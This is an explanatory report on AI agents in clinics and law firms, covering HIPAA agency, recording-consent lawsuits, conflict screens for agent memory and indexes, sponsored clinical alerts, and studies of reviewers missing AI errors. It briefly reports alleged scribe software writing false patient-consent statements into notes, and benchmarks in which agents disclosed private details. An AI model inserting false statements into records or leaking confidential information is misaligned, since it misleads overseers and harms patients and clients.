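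HHS decides whether a business associate is an agent mainly by how much control the provider has over its work. The label in the contract is not decisive. In its discussion of the 2013 rule, HHS emphasized the provider's right to give "interim instructions" during the work. If a clinic can influence a vendor only by changing the contract or suing, the vendor is probably an independent contractor, in which case the clinic is not liable for the vendor's violations under this provision.

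Software almost certainly can't be an agent in this sense. The provision relies on the federal common law of agency, for which courts often look to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The *Restatement* treats only persons as agents and describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it qualifies that description with "at present". Today's AI agents are far more capable than the programs of 2006, but that does not make them legal persons, and agency law assumes an agent who can consent to act for another and owe that person duties.

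Treating the AI as a mere tool doesn't free the clinic from liability. As with the law firm's engagement letter, a message sent by a tool is arguably its user's own act. HHS could then penalise the clinic without proving agency, and liability would no longer be limited to acts within the scope of that agency. A clinic could argue that an employee who sold records was acting outside the job, but it can't easily say that of its own software.

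It is less clear whether the vendor is the clinic's agent, but ordinary use of the software probably doesn't make the vendor an agent. Clinic staff are operating a product when they instruct the AI system, and the vendor's employees may never hear of the instructions. The main reason for doubt is that staff may instruct the system hundreds of times a day, which resembles the continuing control that HHS described. The answer could change if the vendor's staff monitor the system and must adjust it whenever the clinic tells them to.

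If the vendor is the clinic's agent, the clinic can be liable for what the vendor does within the scope of the agency. HHS says careless work can still be within that scope, while conduct solely for the vendor's own benefit generally is not. So the clinic might be liable for a careless update that misdirects 300 messages, but generally not for a vendor secretly selling the records.

The deadline for reporting a breach also depends on whether the vendor is legally the clinic's agent. If it is, the clinic is treated as knowing what the vendor knows, so the clinic's 60 days start when the vendor discovers the breach. An independent vendor may take up to 60 days to tell the clinic, which then has up to 60 days of its own. A clinic that isn't sure which kind of vendor it has should require the vendor to report breaches within a few days.

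A clinic can avoid a penalty for a violation that did not involve willful neglect if it corrects the problem within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about the violation.

### The recording lawsuits

HIPAA does not specifically require a clinic to ask before it records a visit for the patient's care. Some states do, and patients have sued under those states' laws. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording.

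Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, announced in April 2025 that it would use an ambient scribe from Abridge (2025). That November, Jose Saucedo, a patient, filed a proposed class action against Sharp in California state court. According to KPBS (2025), Saucedo did not learn that his July appointment had been recorded until he read the notes from it. The suit alleges that the app sent everything said in the exam room to Abridge's servers, where its employees could review it.

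The complaint alleges that Abridge's software automatically added statements to the notes that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when nobody had asked them. If that is true, the statements meant to protect Sharp are evidence against it, and the clinician should have caught the error when reviewing the note.

Sharp said that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities but that it was "unable to comment on pending litigation", ArcaMax reported. This statement did not address the specific claims, which come from Saucedo's complaint and are not court findings. Saucedo also wants the medical records corrected, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

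The suit cites a California law that allows $5,000 for each violation. At that rate, 10,000 recorded visits could cost $50 million, whether or not anyone misused the audio.

According to TechTarget, patients filed a similar proposed class action in federal court on April 8, 2026, against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other California health systems that used Abridge.

A strong vendor contract would help defend against only some of these claims. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a 2025 case about AI on customer service calls, a federal judge in California let a wiretapping claim proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes. A contract that bars the vendor from reusing audio could weaken that kind of claim. But it would not help with the separate ban on recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, which a clinic can violate by itself.

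The safest design keeps the record of consent away from the software that writes the note. A staff member asks the patient and enters the answer in a separate field, and the recorder stays off unless the answer is yes.

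## How do conflict-of-interest rules apply to an agent?

Lawyers' conflict rules exist largely because people remember what they learn and have interests of their own. Whether an agent retains information depends on how the firm has set it up, and whose interests it serves can depend on how its vendor makes money. An agent might carry one client's information into another client's work, or collect so much information from a website visitor that the firm has to drop an existing client. Even if everyone consents to a recording, the firm can still have a problem if the agent that transcribed it later works for the other side. An agent might also steer a lawyer or physician towards a product whose maker pays the vendor, a kind of influence that a medical records company sold years before today's agents.

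### What the rules assume about knowledge

Rule 1.9 restricts lawyers from working against former clients. It also protects former clients' information from misuse, much as Rule 1.8 does for current clients, unless the information is generally known. A lawyer who knows from representing one bidder that it will pay at most $90 million therefore may not quietly advise a rival to offer $91 million.

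Imputation under Rule 1.10 applies to lawyers, so an agent's knowledge is not imputed across a firm the way a partner's is. However, under a comment to Rule 1.9, a lawyer with general access to all of a firm's files should be presumed to know all of its clients' information. The comment concerns lawyers who change firms, and it puts the burden of proof on the firm facing disqualification. By the same reasoning, a lawyer who can ask a firm-wide agent about any matter has general access to everything and should be presumed to know it.

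The same problem arises when lawyers leave and take a client with them. Rule 1.10 then generally lets the old firm act against that client, but not in the same or a substantially related matter if a remaining lawyer has material confidential information. If the agent can still search the departed client's files, the firm will have trouble showing that none of its remaining lawyers has such information.

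To screen a lawyer or paralegal from a matter, a firm usually has them promise in writing not to discuss it, warns colleagues not to raise it with them, and blocks their access to the files. The firm must do this as soon as it knows, or should know, that it needs a screen. If the interests of two current clients conflict, a screen alone does not let the firm act for both, and it needs their consent.

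The Pennsylvania and Philadelphia Bar Associations' *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that some language models lack safeguards such as ethical walls, also called screens, and may break the conflict rules by letting what they learn from one client's work influence another's. ABA Formal Opinion 512 quotes that warning and adds that a tool that learns from its users can pass information to lawyers whom the firm has screened from it.

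The committees' advice addresses only part of the risk they warn about. They tell lawyers not to enter confidential information into AI that lacks adequate confidentiality and security protections, but an agent can be secure against outsiders and still carry information between two teams in one firm. The committees would also apply Rule 5.3 "with the same force" where AI can function like a human. That would put an agent in a paralegal's position, so its knowledge would not disqualify the firm, but the firm would ordinarily have to screen the agent. The opinion doesn't draw that conclusion, and it is only advisory.

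The New York state bar task force's *AI & Generative AI Guidelines* (2024) told lawyers that using AI in one case could create a conflict with another client. It said they should identify and address such conflicts, seek informed consent if necessary, and get an assurance that the provider will keep each client's information separate. The New York State Bar Association gave conflicts their own guideline, 7A, in the set it approved in October 2026. The commentary on conflicts in that set is about a page long, compared with about twelve pages on supervision. The New York City Bar's 2024 opinion on generative AI refers lawyers to conflict rules 1.7 through 1.12, according to Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2024-5*.

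The Oregon State Bar's suggestions are closer to technical instructions. They include keeping client information out of a chatbot's training data, isolating each client's information from other clients', and protecting it from unauthorised systems, "which may include other chatbots".

### Memory, search indexes and trained models

A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set in training, and on the text it receives for the current task. Two teams can therefore use the same model without sharing information, much as they can use the same word processor. Information moves between them through what the firm or the vendor adds to the model.

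An agent's memory is a store of notes that it writes during one task and reads at the start of another. A conflict-of-interest screen requires a separate store for each matter. Notes meant for the whole firm, such as a partner's preferred style of letter, can stay shared if a person first checks them for client information.

A search index is harder to screen because it usually holds its own copy of the text, so locking the original folder isn't enough. To make documents searchable by meaning, software cuts them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers. It converts the agent's question the same way and returns the passages with the closest numbers. The software has to check permissions on every search, before the model sees any result. The check has to cover file names too, because a name such as "Castle bid, final" would reveal the bid to a rival's team.

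Fine-tuning, which is further training on a firm's own documents, is the hardest case because it spreads the documents' effect across the model's weights, leaving no separate passage to which the firm can restrict access. The firm must either keep client documents out of shared training or train a separate adapter (a small file of extra weights) for each client and load it only for that client's work.

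An agent is easier to screen than a person in one respect. If information is only in the agent's memory or an index, a firm can remove it completely. When a firm screens a paralegal, it has to rely on the paralegal to keep a promise, because no one can make a person forget.

### A buyer and its competitor

Suppose a law firm acts for Alder, which wants to buy Castle. The firm's agent reads Alder's private valuation, which sets a maximum price of $90 million. Six months later, while Alder is still interested, its competitor Birch, which also wants to buy Castle, asks another team at the firm to act for it.

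The firm would now have two clients, Alder and Birch, pursuing the same company, so it needs informed consent from both, however good its software is. Getting consent is awkward because the firm can't tell either client about the other's plans without the other's permission. England's code for solicitors has an express exception for clients "competing for the same objective", which also requires written consent and, where appropriate, safeguards for confidential information. Suppose both clients agree, on condition that neither client's team can use the other client's information.

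| Set-up for Birch's team | What the agent does | Has Alder's information carried over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New session, Birch's files only, no saved memory | Suggests $84 million, based on Castle's published accounts | No |
| Memory shared with Alder's team | Reads a saved note that Castle is worth "up to 90" | Yes |
| Shared index with no permission check | Finds Alder's valuation and suggests $91 million without giving a reason | Yes, though none of Alder's words appear |
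| Model fine-tuned on Alder's files | Suggests $91 million | Possibly; a log of the session cannot settle it |
| Birch's files and a checklist written after the work for Alder | Asks about Castle's pension debts | No, if any careful buyer would ask; yes, if the item is there because Alder found a hidden shortfall |

The case in the third row is the most dangerous because a lawyer who reviews the advice sees only a plausible number. An ordinary activity log would not help much, since it records what the agent did but not what it had read.

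To prove that nothing carried over from Alder's work, the firm needs a record of what went into the model during Birch's. The record should include every passage and memory note the software supplied, every search and its results, the permissions in force at the time, and the model's version and training history. If none of Alder's material is in that record or in the model's training data, the agent had no access to the $90 million figure, which is more than any firm could prove about a paralegal. The record has to be complete and protected from undetected edits. Someone outside both teams should keep it, because it contains Birch's secrets too.

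The firm can also test the screen, for example by putting an invented code name in Alder's folder and then asking the agent, from Birch's side, to find it. If the agent finds the name, the screen isn't working, though a failed search doesn't prove that it always works.

An English case shows how sceptical a court might be of information barriers. In *Bolkiah v KPMG* (1998), the House of Lords stopped the accounting firm KPMG from working on an investigation that affected a former client, Prince Jefri of Brunei, even though the firm had put up a barrier between its teams. Because KPMG held relevant confidential information, it had to show there was no real risk of that information reaching the new team. The judges trusted barriers that were an established part of a firm's structure more than those set up for one occasion. Separate workspaces for every matter would fit that preference much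 better than a filter installed after Alder complained.

### Has a court disqualified a firm over an agent's knowledge?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have disqualified a law firm because of information an AI system held, and no bar body appears to have disciplined a lawyer for it. The closest decisions involve people and vendors. In *Richards v. Jain*, a court disqualified a firm because of what its paralegal had read. In *Gordon v. Kaleida Health* (2013), a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to remove a document-processing company that had scanned and coded documents for the defence and then went to work for the plaintiffs, because the defence had not shown that the company had received confidential information that would justify removal. That argument would be much weaker for an agent that had read and summarised the same documents.

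The lack of cases is only weak evidence that agents rarely cause conflicts, because these conflicts are hard for clients to detect. A former client can usually find out when its lawyer joins an opposing firm, but Alder cannot see what is in its law firm's search index. If Birch made a suspiciously good bid, there could be many innocent explanations.

### Visitors who never become clients

The firm's agent also collects facts from people who visit its website. Suppose a visitor describes a car crash with a driver who is already the firm's client, and mentions that she was looking at her phone just before the impact. Under Rule 1.18, the firm may not use or reveal her admission, and because it could significantly harm her, the firm may have to stop acting for the other driver.

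The Oregon State Bar applies the rule to "disqualifying information" that a lawyer receives through a chatbot, so a firm can't avoid the rule by arguing that only software received the admission. Under the Model Rule, the firm can keep its existing client without the visitor's consent only if the lawyer who received the information took reasonable measures to avoid learning more than was needed to decide whether to take the case. The firm must also screen that lawyer and notify the visitor, much as it would for a lawyer who brought a conflict from another firm. The firm may lose this exception if its agent opens with "Tell me what happened."

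The firm should therefore split intake into two stages and run the conflict check between them. Before the check, the agent needs only the names of the visitor and everyone else involved, the type of case, and the date and place of the crash. It shouldn't ask about fault, injuries or what settlement the visitor would accept until the check is clear. Visitors volunteer information they weren't asked for, so a form with fixed fields is safer than a conversation. If the visitor starts to tell her story anyway, the agent can interrupt and explain that the firm has to check names first.

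If the check finds a match, or a possible match such as another J. Smith, the agent should stop and pass the visitor to a person. The firm can tell her that it can't take the case and that she should see another lawyer soon because deadlines may apply. It shouldn't explain why it can't take the case, since its client's identity may be confidential. Oregon's bar also advises firms to enter prospective clients in their conflict system promptly once they have enough information. That should include people the firm turns away, because their opponents may contact it later.

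The Oregon bar recommends that a responsible lawyer promptly review what the chatbot has said to visitors, but a lawyer who reads the transcript also reads the admission about the phone. If that lawyer works on the other driver's case, the review makes the conflict much worse. The first notice should therefore contain only names and the type of case. If there is a match, someone with no part in the existing case should read the rest. The bar allows trained staff to do this review, which helps because a nonlawyer's knowledge does not disqualify the firm.

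Some people consult lawyers just to stop them from acting for the other side, a tactic best known from divorces. A spouse using an AI agent could send a detailed account to fifty firms in an afternoon. Under a comment to Rule 1.18, anyone who contacts a lawyer for that purpose gets no protection, but the firm would have to show the purpose. Fifty near-identical messages would be good evidence, but each firm sees only the message it received. A firm can protect itself more reliably by limiting what its own agent will accept before the conflict check.

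A firm can also ask visitors to agree in advance that nothing they disclose will prevent it from acting for someone else. Such an agreement requires informed consent, and a ticked box under a long notice is poor evidence that an injured person understood what they were giving up.

### When the vendor has an interest

Opposing law firms can usually buy agents from the same vendor without a conflict, just as they can use the same legal database. The vendor isn't either client's lawyer, so it owes them no duty of loyalty. The main concern is whether it keeps the two firms' information separate, which is mostly a matter for the contract. A conflict can arise, however, if the vendor's employees help set up the agent for a particular lawsuit, because they may then learn both sides' strategies.

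A vendor with a stake in the outcome is more worrying. Suppose a company that finances lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings also supplies the agent that advises on settlement offers. The company might prefer to hold out for a large award when the client needs the money now. If the lawyer has a duty to that company or owns shares in it, Rule 1.7 applies directly because the lawyer's own interests are involved. A lawyer who doesn't know about the company's stake may have no conflict, even though the advice is biased, but may still have breached the duty of competence by not asking who owned the product.

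Model Rule 5.4 protects lawyers' professional judgment from direction by others, but the relevant provision refers to direction by a "person". The *AI & Generative AI Guidelines* acknowledge that AI is not a person, but still tell lawyers not to rely exclusively on it for legal advice. That advice is sensible but may not be enough to protect against a biased recommendation. For example, if an agent suggests three expert witnesses who all paid to be listed, a lawyer can weigh them carefully and still be choosing from a bad list.

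Payment for new clients raises a similar problem. Model Rule 7.2 lets lawyers pay for advertising but, with some exceptions, forbids them to give anything of value for a recommendation of their services. If a firm pays a vendor a fee for every visitor who signs up, and the vendor's agent tells visitors that the firm is the best choice for their case, the arrangement looks very much like a paid recommendation. The fee also gives the vendor a reason to design an agent that sends engagement letters too readily.

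### Practice Fusion

The clearest example of a vendor selling influence over professionals is Practice Fusion, a company that gave its electronic records software free to small medical practices and earned much of its money from drug companies. The software could display "clinical decision support" alerts while a clinician was working on a patient's record, such as a reminder that a vaccination was due.

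In 2016 Practice Fusion took nearly $1 million from an opioid maker to create an alert about pain. News reports identified the maker as Purdue Pharma, which sold OxyContin, an extended-release opioid. In its pitch, Practice Fusion estimated that the alert could bring in almost 3,000 more patients and up to $11.3 million in sales. Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert, which prompted clinicians to record how much pain a patient was in and then listed treatments that included extended-release opioids. In March 2016, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised clinicians to start patients with chronic pain on short-acting opioids if they prescribed opioids at all.

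The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, so Purdue paid less than half a cent for each appearance. Clinicians had no reason to think that a drug company had helped write it. According to prosecutors, clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, but that comparison alone doesn't show how many of the prescriptions the alert caused.

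In January 2020 the Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million, about $26 million of it to settle criminal charges and the rest to settle civil claims. It was the department's first criminal case against a records vendor. The civil claims also covered 13 other sponsored alerts and allegations that the company had obtained government certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme under an agreement that postponed prosecution on conditions that included submitting sponsored alerts to an independent overseer and publishing documents about what it had done. Purdue pleaded guilty that November to federal charges, one of which concerned its payments to Practice Fusion.

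### What counts as a kickback?

The Anti-Kickback Statute covers payments for recommending a product that a federal health programme may pay for, as well as payments for referrals. The payer and the recipient each face up to ten years in prison. Most federal appeals courts that have decided the question hold that the statute applies if one purpose of a payment was to induce such business, even if the payment also had a legitimate purpose. A claim to Medicare that results from a kickback is also a false claim, and the government can recover three times its loss. False claims account for much of the money in kickback settlements.

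A physician who followed the pain alert without knowing about the payment did not break the statute, which covers only knowing and willful conduct. But the physician might still have fallen below the standard of care by prescribing the wrong drug. The same problem can arise with laboratory tests. In 2022 another records company, Modernizing Medicine, paid $45 million to settle allegations that included taking money from a laboratory to steer its users' tests there.

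The Stark law is stricter about physicians' own investments because it applies regardless of intent. Suppose an agent sends a Medicare patient's blood test to the nearest laboratory, and the physician who signs the order is a part owner of that laboratory. Unless an exception applies, the laboratory can't bill Medicare for the test, even if no one noticed the connection. A clinic should therefore give its agent a list of the businesses each physician has to avoid.

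Practice Fusion settled, so no court decided when a sponsored prompt becomes a kickback. Courts have since been cautious about treating payments to marketers as kickbacks. In *United States v. Sorensen* (2025), a federal appeals court in Chicago overturned the conviction of a man who had paid firms to find customers for orthopaedic braces. The firms sent physicians pre-filled prescription forms. The court found that the payments were not for referrals, because the firms had no authority or special influence over the physicians, who rejected about 80 per cent of the forms.

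The decision would help a vendor whose agent queues orders for physicians to approve, but only if the physicians really decide. A physician who approves forty refills in two minutes has given the agent much more influence than those firms had. The clinic's approval rate could become evidence against the vendor, which will have difficulty presenting its product as mere advertising if physicians accept 99 per cent of what the agent proposes.

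### Advertising in clinical AI

Newer products use Practice Fusion's business model. OpenEvidence, an AI system that answers clinicians' medical questions, is free to verified US clinicians and sells advertising, largely to drug and device makers. Investors valued it at $12 billion in January 2026. It also offers software that drafts visit notes, so, as with Practice Fusion, a company that depends on advertising supplies software used to write the patient's record. Doximity, a professional network for physicians, earns much of its revenue from drug companies' marketing and gives its members free AI tools. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it promised to keep ads away from health topics.

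None of this shows that these companies are doing what Practice Fusion did. OpenEvidence says advertisers don't influence its answers, and drug makers have advertised lawfully in medical journals for generations. A labelled advertisement beside an answer is different from a secret payment to change the answer. Free tools also help small clinics that could not otherwise afford them.

The distinction between answers and advertisements is harder to keep in an agent. If an advertisement appears beside the agent's answer, a physician can tell the two apart. If a sponsor pays for the follow-up question that the agent suggests, the advertisement is part of the consultation. If the sponsor's drug is the default in an order that the agent prepares, the physician may never see an advertisement. This last arrangement closely resembles Practice Fusion's, and the agent would also have done most of the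 prescribing.

A clinic can ask the vendor to disclose every payment from a drug, device or laboratory company and to promise in the contract that no sponsor can affect recommendations, rankings or defaults. It can also check the agent's recommendations itself. If guidelines treat three blood pressure drugs as equally suitable and the agent proposes the sponsor's drug in 70 per cent of cases, the clinic should ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as which drugs local insurers cover. The clinic has to compare many patients to find such a pattern, because each recommendation can look reasonable to the physician who approves it.

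## How well do professionals catch an agent's mistakes?

Most of the rules so far rely on a person to notice an agent's mistakes. In experiments, doctors who review AI output miss a large share of its errors, even with training and more time than a busy clinic allows. Researchers have studied lawyers much less. AI systems can already do some of this checking better than people, but they tend to overlook omissions, and even a correct warning helps only if someone acts on it.

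### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

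Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three with flawed advice, it was about 28 points on those.

The trial was small, and no clinic would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. But these physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the advice. The physician in the earlier example, who has 50 minutes for 150 drafts, gets 20 seconds for each.

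Experience helps professionals catch mistakes, but even very experienced ones miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8 per cent of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers rated 45.5 per cent correctly. When the suggestion was right, very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent correctly.

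Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

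The researchers then looked at cases where the physician had initially been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These groups are small, and the cases with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, the result suggests that the basis for a recommendation can mislead clinicians, whereas the FDA's exemption for advisory software assumes that they can protect themselves by reviewing it.

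Reviewers who sometimes defer to a wrong answer can still do better with AI than without it, if the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a system whose prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3 per cent. Using the system corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 readings and reduced accuracy in 32.

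*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which physicians' notes were similar whether or not a chatbot had helped with the visit. This is decent evidence that physicians in real clinics don't copy AI output wholesale, but it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

### Messages and notes

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the clinic's message queue. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with any given error, Epocrates reports. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.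 Yet 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

This was a simulation. Physicians might take more care with a real patient, or they might take less because a real queue is longer and comes at the end of a day's work.

Studies of ambient scribes have mostly counted errors in the drafts, and few have compared the drafts with the notes clinicians sign. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at UC Davis in California assessed 356 drafts from their own visits in 2024. They found that 18 per cent of the drafts left something out, 11.5 per cent contained invented information, and 5.3 per cent had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

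Physicians left 14.9 per cent of 960 notes unedited, according to separate data from the scribe's vendor. Many of those notes probably needed no edits, because two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no faults. The differences between physicians are more troubling. Some changed about 2 per cent of the words on average and others almost 70 per cent, and draft quality alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A survey of British GPs in *Ambient AI in primary care* found a similar spread, with 41 per cent of users correcting nearly all their AI-written documentation and 16 per cent correcting a tenth of it or less.

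Newer products still make serious mistakes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each finding. In 31.3 per cent of the notes, the panel left at least one error unrefuted. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls, much like the "lungs clear" in the earlier example. The scribes had no patient records to work from, which accounts for some of the errors.

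An error rate also depends heavily on how strictly the person or model reviewing the notes judges errors. In the same study, a single model reviewing a single set of notes confirmed 9.3 per cent of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79 per cent under a lenient one. A clinic therefore learns very little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless it also sees the instructions their reviewers followed.

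Clinicians' own notes have errors too, so they are the fair comparison for AI notes. UW Medicine describes a Veterans Health Administration test in which 30 raters scored notes from five standardised visits without knowing who or what had written them. Human notes scored higher than those of 11 AI scribes in all five visits.

### What the legal tests measure

Researchers have tested legal AI tools far more than they have tested the lawyers who review the output. In the best-known randomised trial, by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), law students did a series of legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with a research tool that retrieves real legal sources and bases its answers on them.

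Midpage's *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) reports that work done with the retrieval tool contained substantially fewer invented citations than work done with o1-preview, and that both tools made the students more productive on most tasks. Midpage sells a research tool of the same kind, so it has a reason to stress this result. It also concedes that retrieval does not eliminate invented citations.

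The invented citations were in the students' own work, which matters for supervision because it means the students either hadn't checked them or had checked badly. This may not hold for licensed professionals or newer models, however, since students have no licence to lose and o1-preview is now more than two years old.

Accuracy scores go out of date even faster. Stanford researchers found in 2024 that leading legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of test questions. People still quote those figures, but vendors have since replaced the models that were tested. By October 2025, in a test by the company Vals AI, specialised legal tools and ChatGPT both answered research questions more accurately than a comparison group of lawyers.

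Testing an agent's answers covers only part of its job. An agent can answer legal questions correctly and still open the wrong client's file, miscount a deadline or send a good letter to the wrong address. To test for such mistakes, a firm has to give the agent a whole task in a copy of the firm's systems and inspect what changed.

Retrieval also changes the kind of mistake a lawyer has to catch, from an invented case to a real one that doesn't support the point. The dermatology study suggests that reviewers check a wrong claim less carefully when a real source is attached to it.

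### Do agents keep secrets?

Two benchmarks from 2025 measure whether agents disclose information they shouldn't. AgentDAM, from researchers at Meta, gives an agent a task on a website, such as writing a post, along with background text that contains both the details needed for the task and irrelevant private details. The agent fails if it uses the private details. This test closely resembles the email about the witness interview, where the agent needed the client's free dates but had no reason to mention the hospital.

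CRMArena-Pro, from Salesforce, tests whether an agent working with a simulated company's customer records will refuse requests for information it should withhold, such as another customer's details. The agents tested almost never refused unless they were instructed to protect confidential information, and adding such instructions often made them worse at their ordinary tasks. Newer models may do much better, so a firm should ask for results on the model it is buying, with the instructions and permissions it plans to use.

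Neither benchmark covers what the provider keeps or what an agent remembers from one matter to another. They also don't test the human reviewer, who may be especially bad at catching this kind of mistake. A lawyer checking whether an email is correct can easily overlook the mention of the hospital, because the statement is true.

A firm could run a small version of AgentDAM itself by writing 100 scheduling tasks, putting an irrelevant secret in each file and counting the replies that mention one. Even if none did, the true leak rate could still be about 3 per cent, which is nearly two leaks a day for an agent that sends 60 emails a day.

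### How many errors get past a reviewer?

The following calculation is illustrative and uses assumed inputs. The number of errors that get past the reviewer each day is the daily volume of work, times the agent's error rate, times the share of errors the reviewer misses.

Suppose the clinic's physician reviews 150 items a day and 5 per cent of them contain a significant error, close to the share of UC Davis drafts that had a potentially serious error. If the physician catches 30 per cent of these errors, roughly the rate for physicians in the message experiment, then 150 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 5.25 errors get through each day, or 1,155 over 220 working days.

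| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors that pass per day | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | 30 per cent | 5.25 | 1,155 |
| 5 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.75 | 165 |
| 1 per cent | 30 per cent | 1.05 | 231 |

A much better agent therefore does almost as much good as a reviewer who is three times as observant, and is probably easier to get. But reviewers may catch a smaller share of mistakes as the agent improves, because people searching for something, such as a weapon in airport luggage, miss it more often when it is rare. A physician who has approved 400 good drafts in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully.

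Few clinics know what share of an agent's mistakes their physicians catch. A clinic could measure this by adding drafts with deliberate errors to the review queue and counting how many errors the physicians find, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. These drafts must never reach a patient, so the software has to withdraw any that a physician approves.

### Full review, sampling or automatic checks

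The next table shows other ways the same physician could spend the 50 minutes. The error rate is still 5 per cent, so the agent makes 7.5 errors a day. The physician is assumed to catch 90 per cent of errors when there is time to read properly. An automatic checker is assumed to flag 80 per cent of the errors and to wrongly flag 10 per cent of the good items.

| Method | What the physician reads | Errors that pass per day |
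| --- | --- | --- |
| Full review | All 150 items, 20 seconds each | 5.25 |
| Sampling | 15 random items, 200 seconds each | 6.8 |
| Automatic check first | About 20 flagged items, 148 seconds each | 2.1 |

On these numbers, the automatic check does much better than hurried full review. It would still do better if it flagged only 40 per cent of the errors, because the physician would have time to read each flagged item.

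Sampling comes last because it leaves 135 items unread. But sampling, as in the last phase of Utah's pilot, can reveal mistakes that nothing else has flagged. A clinic can also choose some of the sample by risk. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* applies this idea to medical transcripts, using disagreement between speech-recognition models to decide what people should check.

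Careful full review would work better than all three, but at 200 seconds an item it would take more than eight hours a day. It can also cancel out the time the agent saves. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 patient message conversations, which found that AI drafts often lacked clinical context and could add editing work. Full review still makes sense for the citations in a motion, which take minutes to check.

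### Can AI check better than people?

The figures in the table depend on the assumed quality of the checker, and there is decent evidence that AI can check well. Fox and colleagues cite an AI checker that compared statements in hospital summaries with the patient's record. It agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements.

Human judgement is also a less reliable benchmark than the rules imply. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), pairs of physicians independently assessed the same visits for errors and agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict.

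In a study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, an AI system checked the clinicians' work, a reversal of the usual roles. The system read the patient's record as the clinician filled it in. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice, and red for a serious problem that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the system made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the system used.

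At first, clinicians often overlooked or ignored the red alerts. About 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, roughly the same as in the comparison group, whose clinicians couldn't see the alerts. After Penda made the system more reliable and encouraged staff to use it, the figure fell to 20 per cent.

A later randomised trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was less encouraging. It followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of those whose clinicians had the system and 2.0 per cent of the others, not a significant difference. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The clinicians with the system did write better notes and record more appropriate treatment plans.

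The study's most useful finding for supervision is that clinicians often responded poorly to AI warnings that were mostly sound. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed it fully in only 195 and rejected it in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716.

It is unclear whether a human reviewer adds anything. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored only two points higher than physicians without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than that same group. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI were still not clearly better than AI alone.

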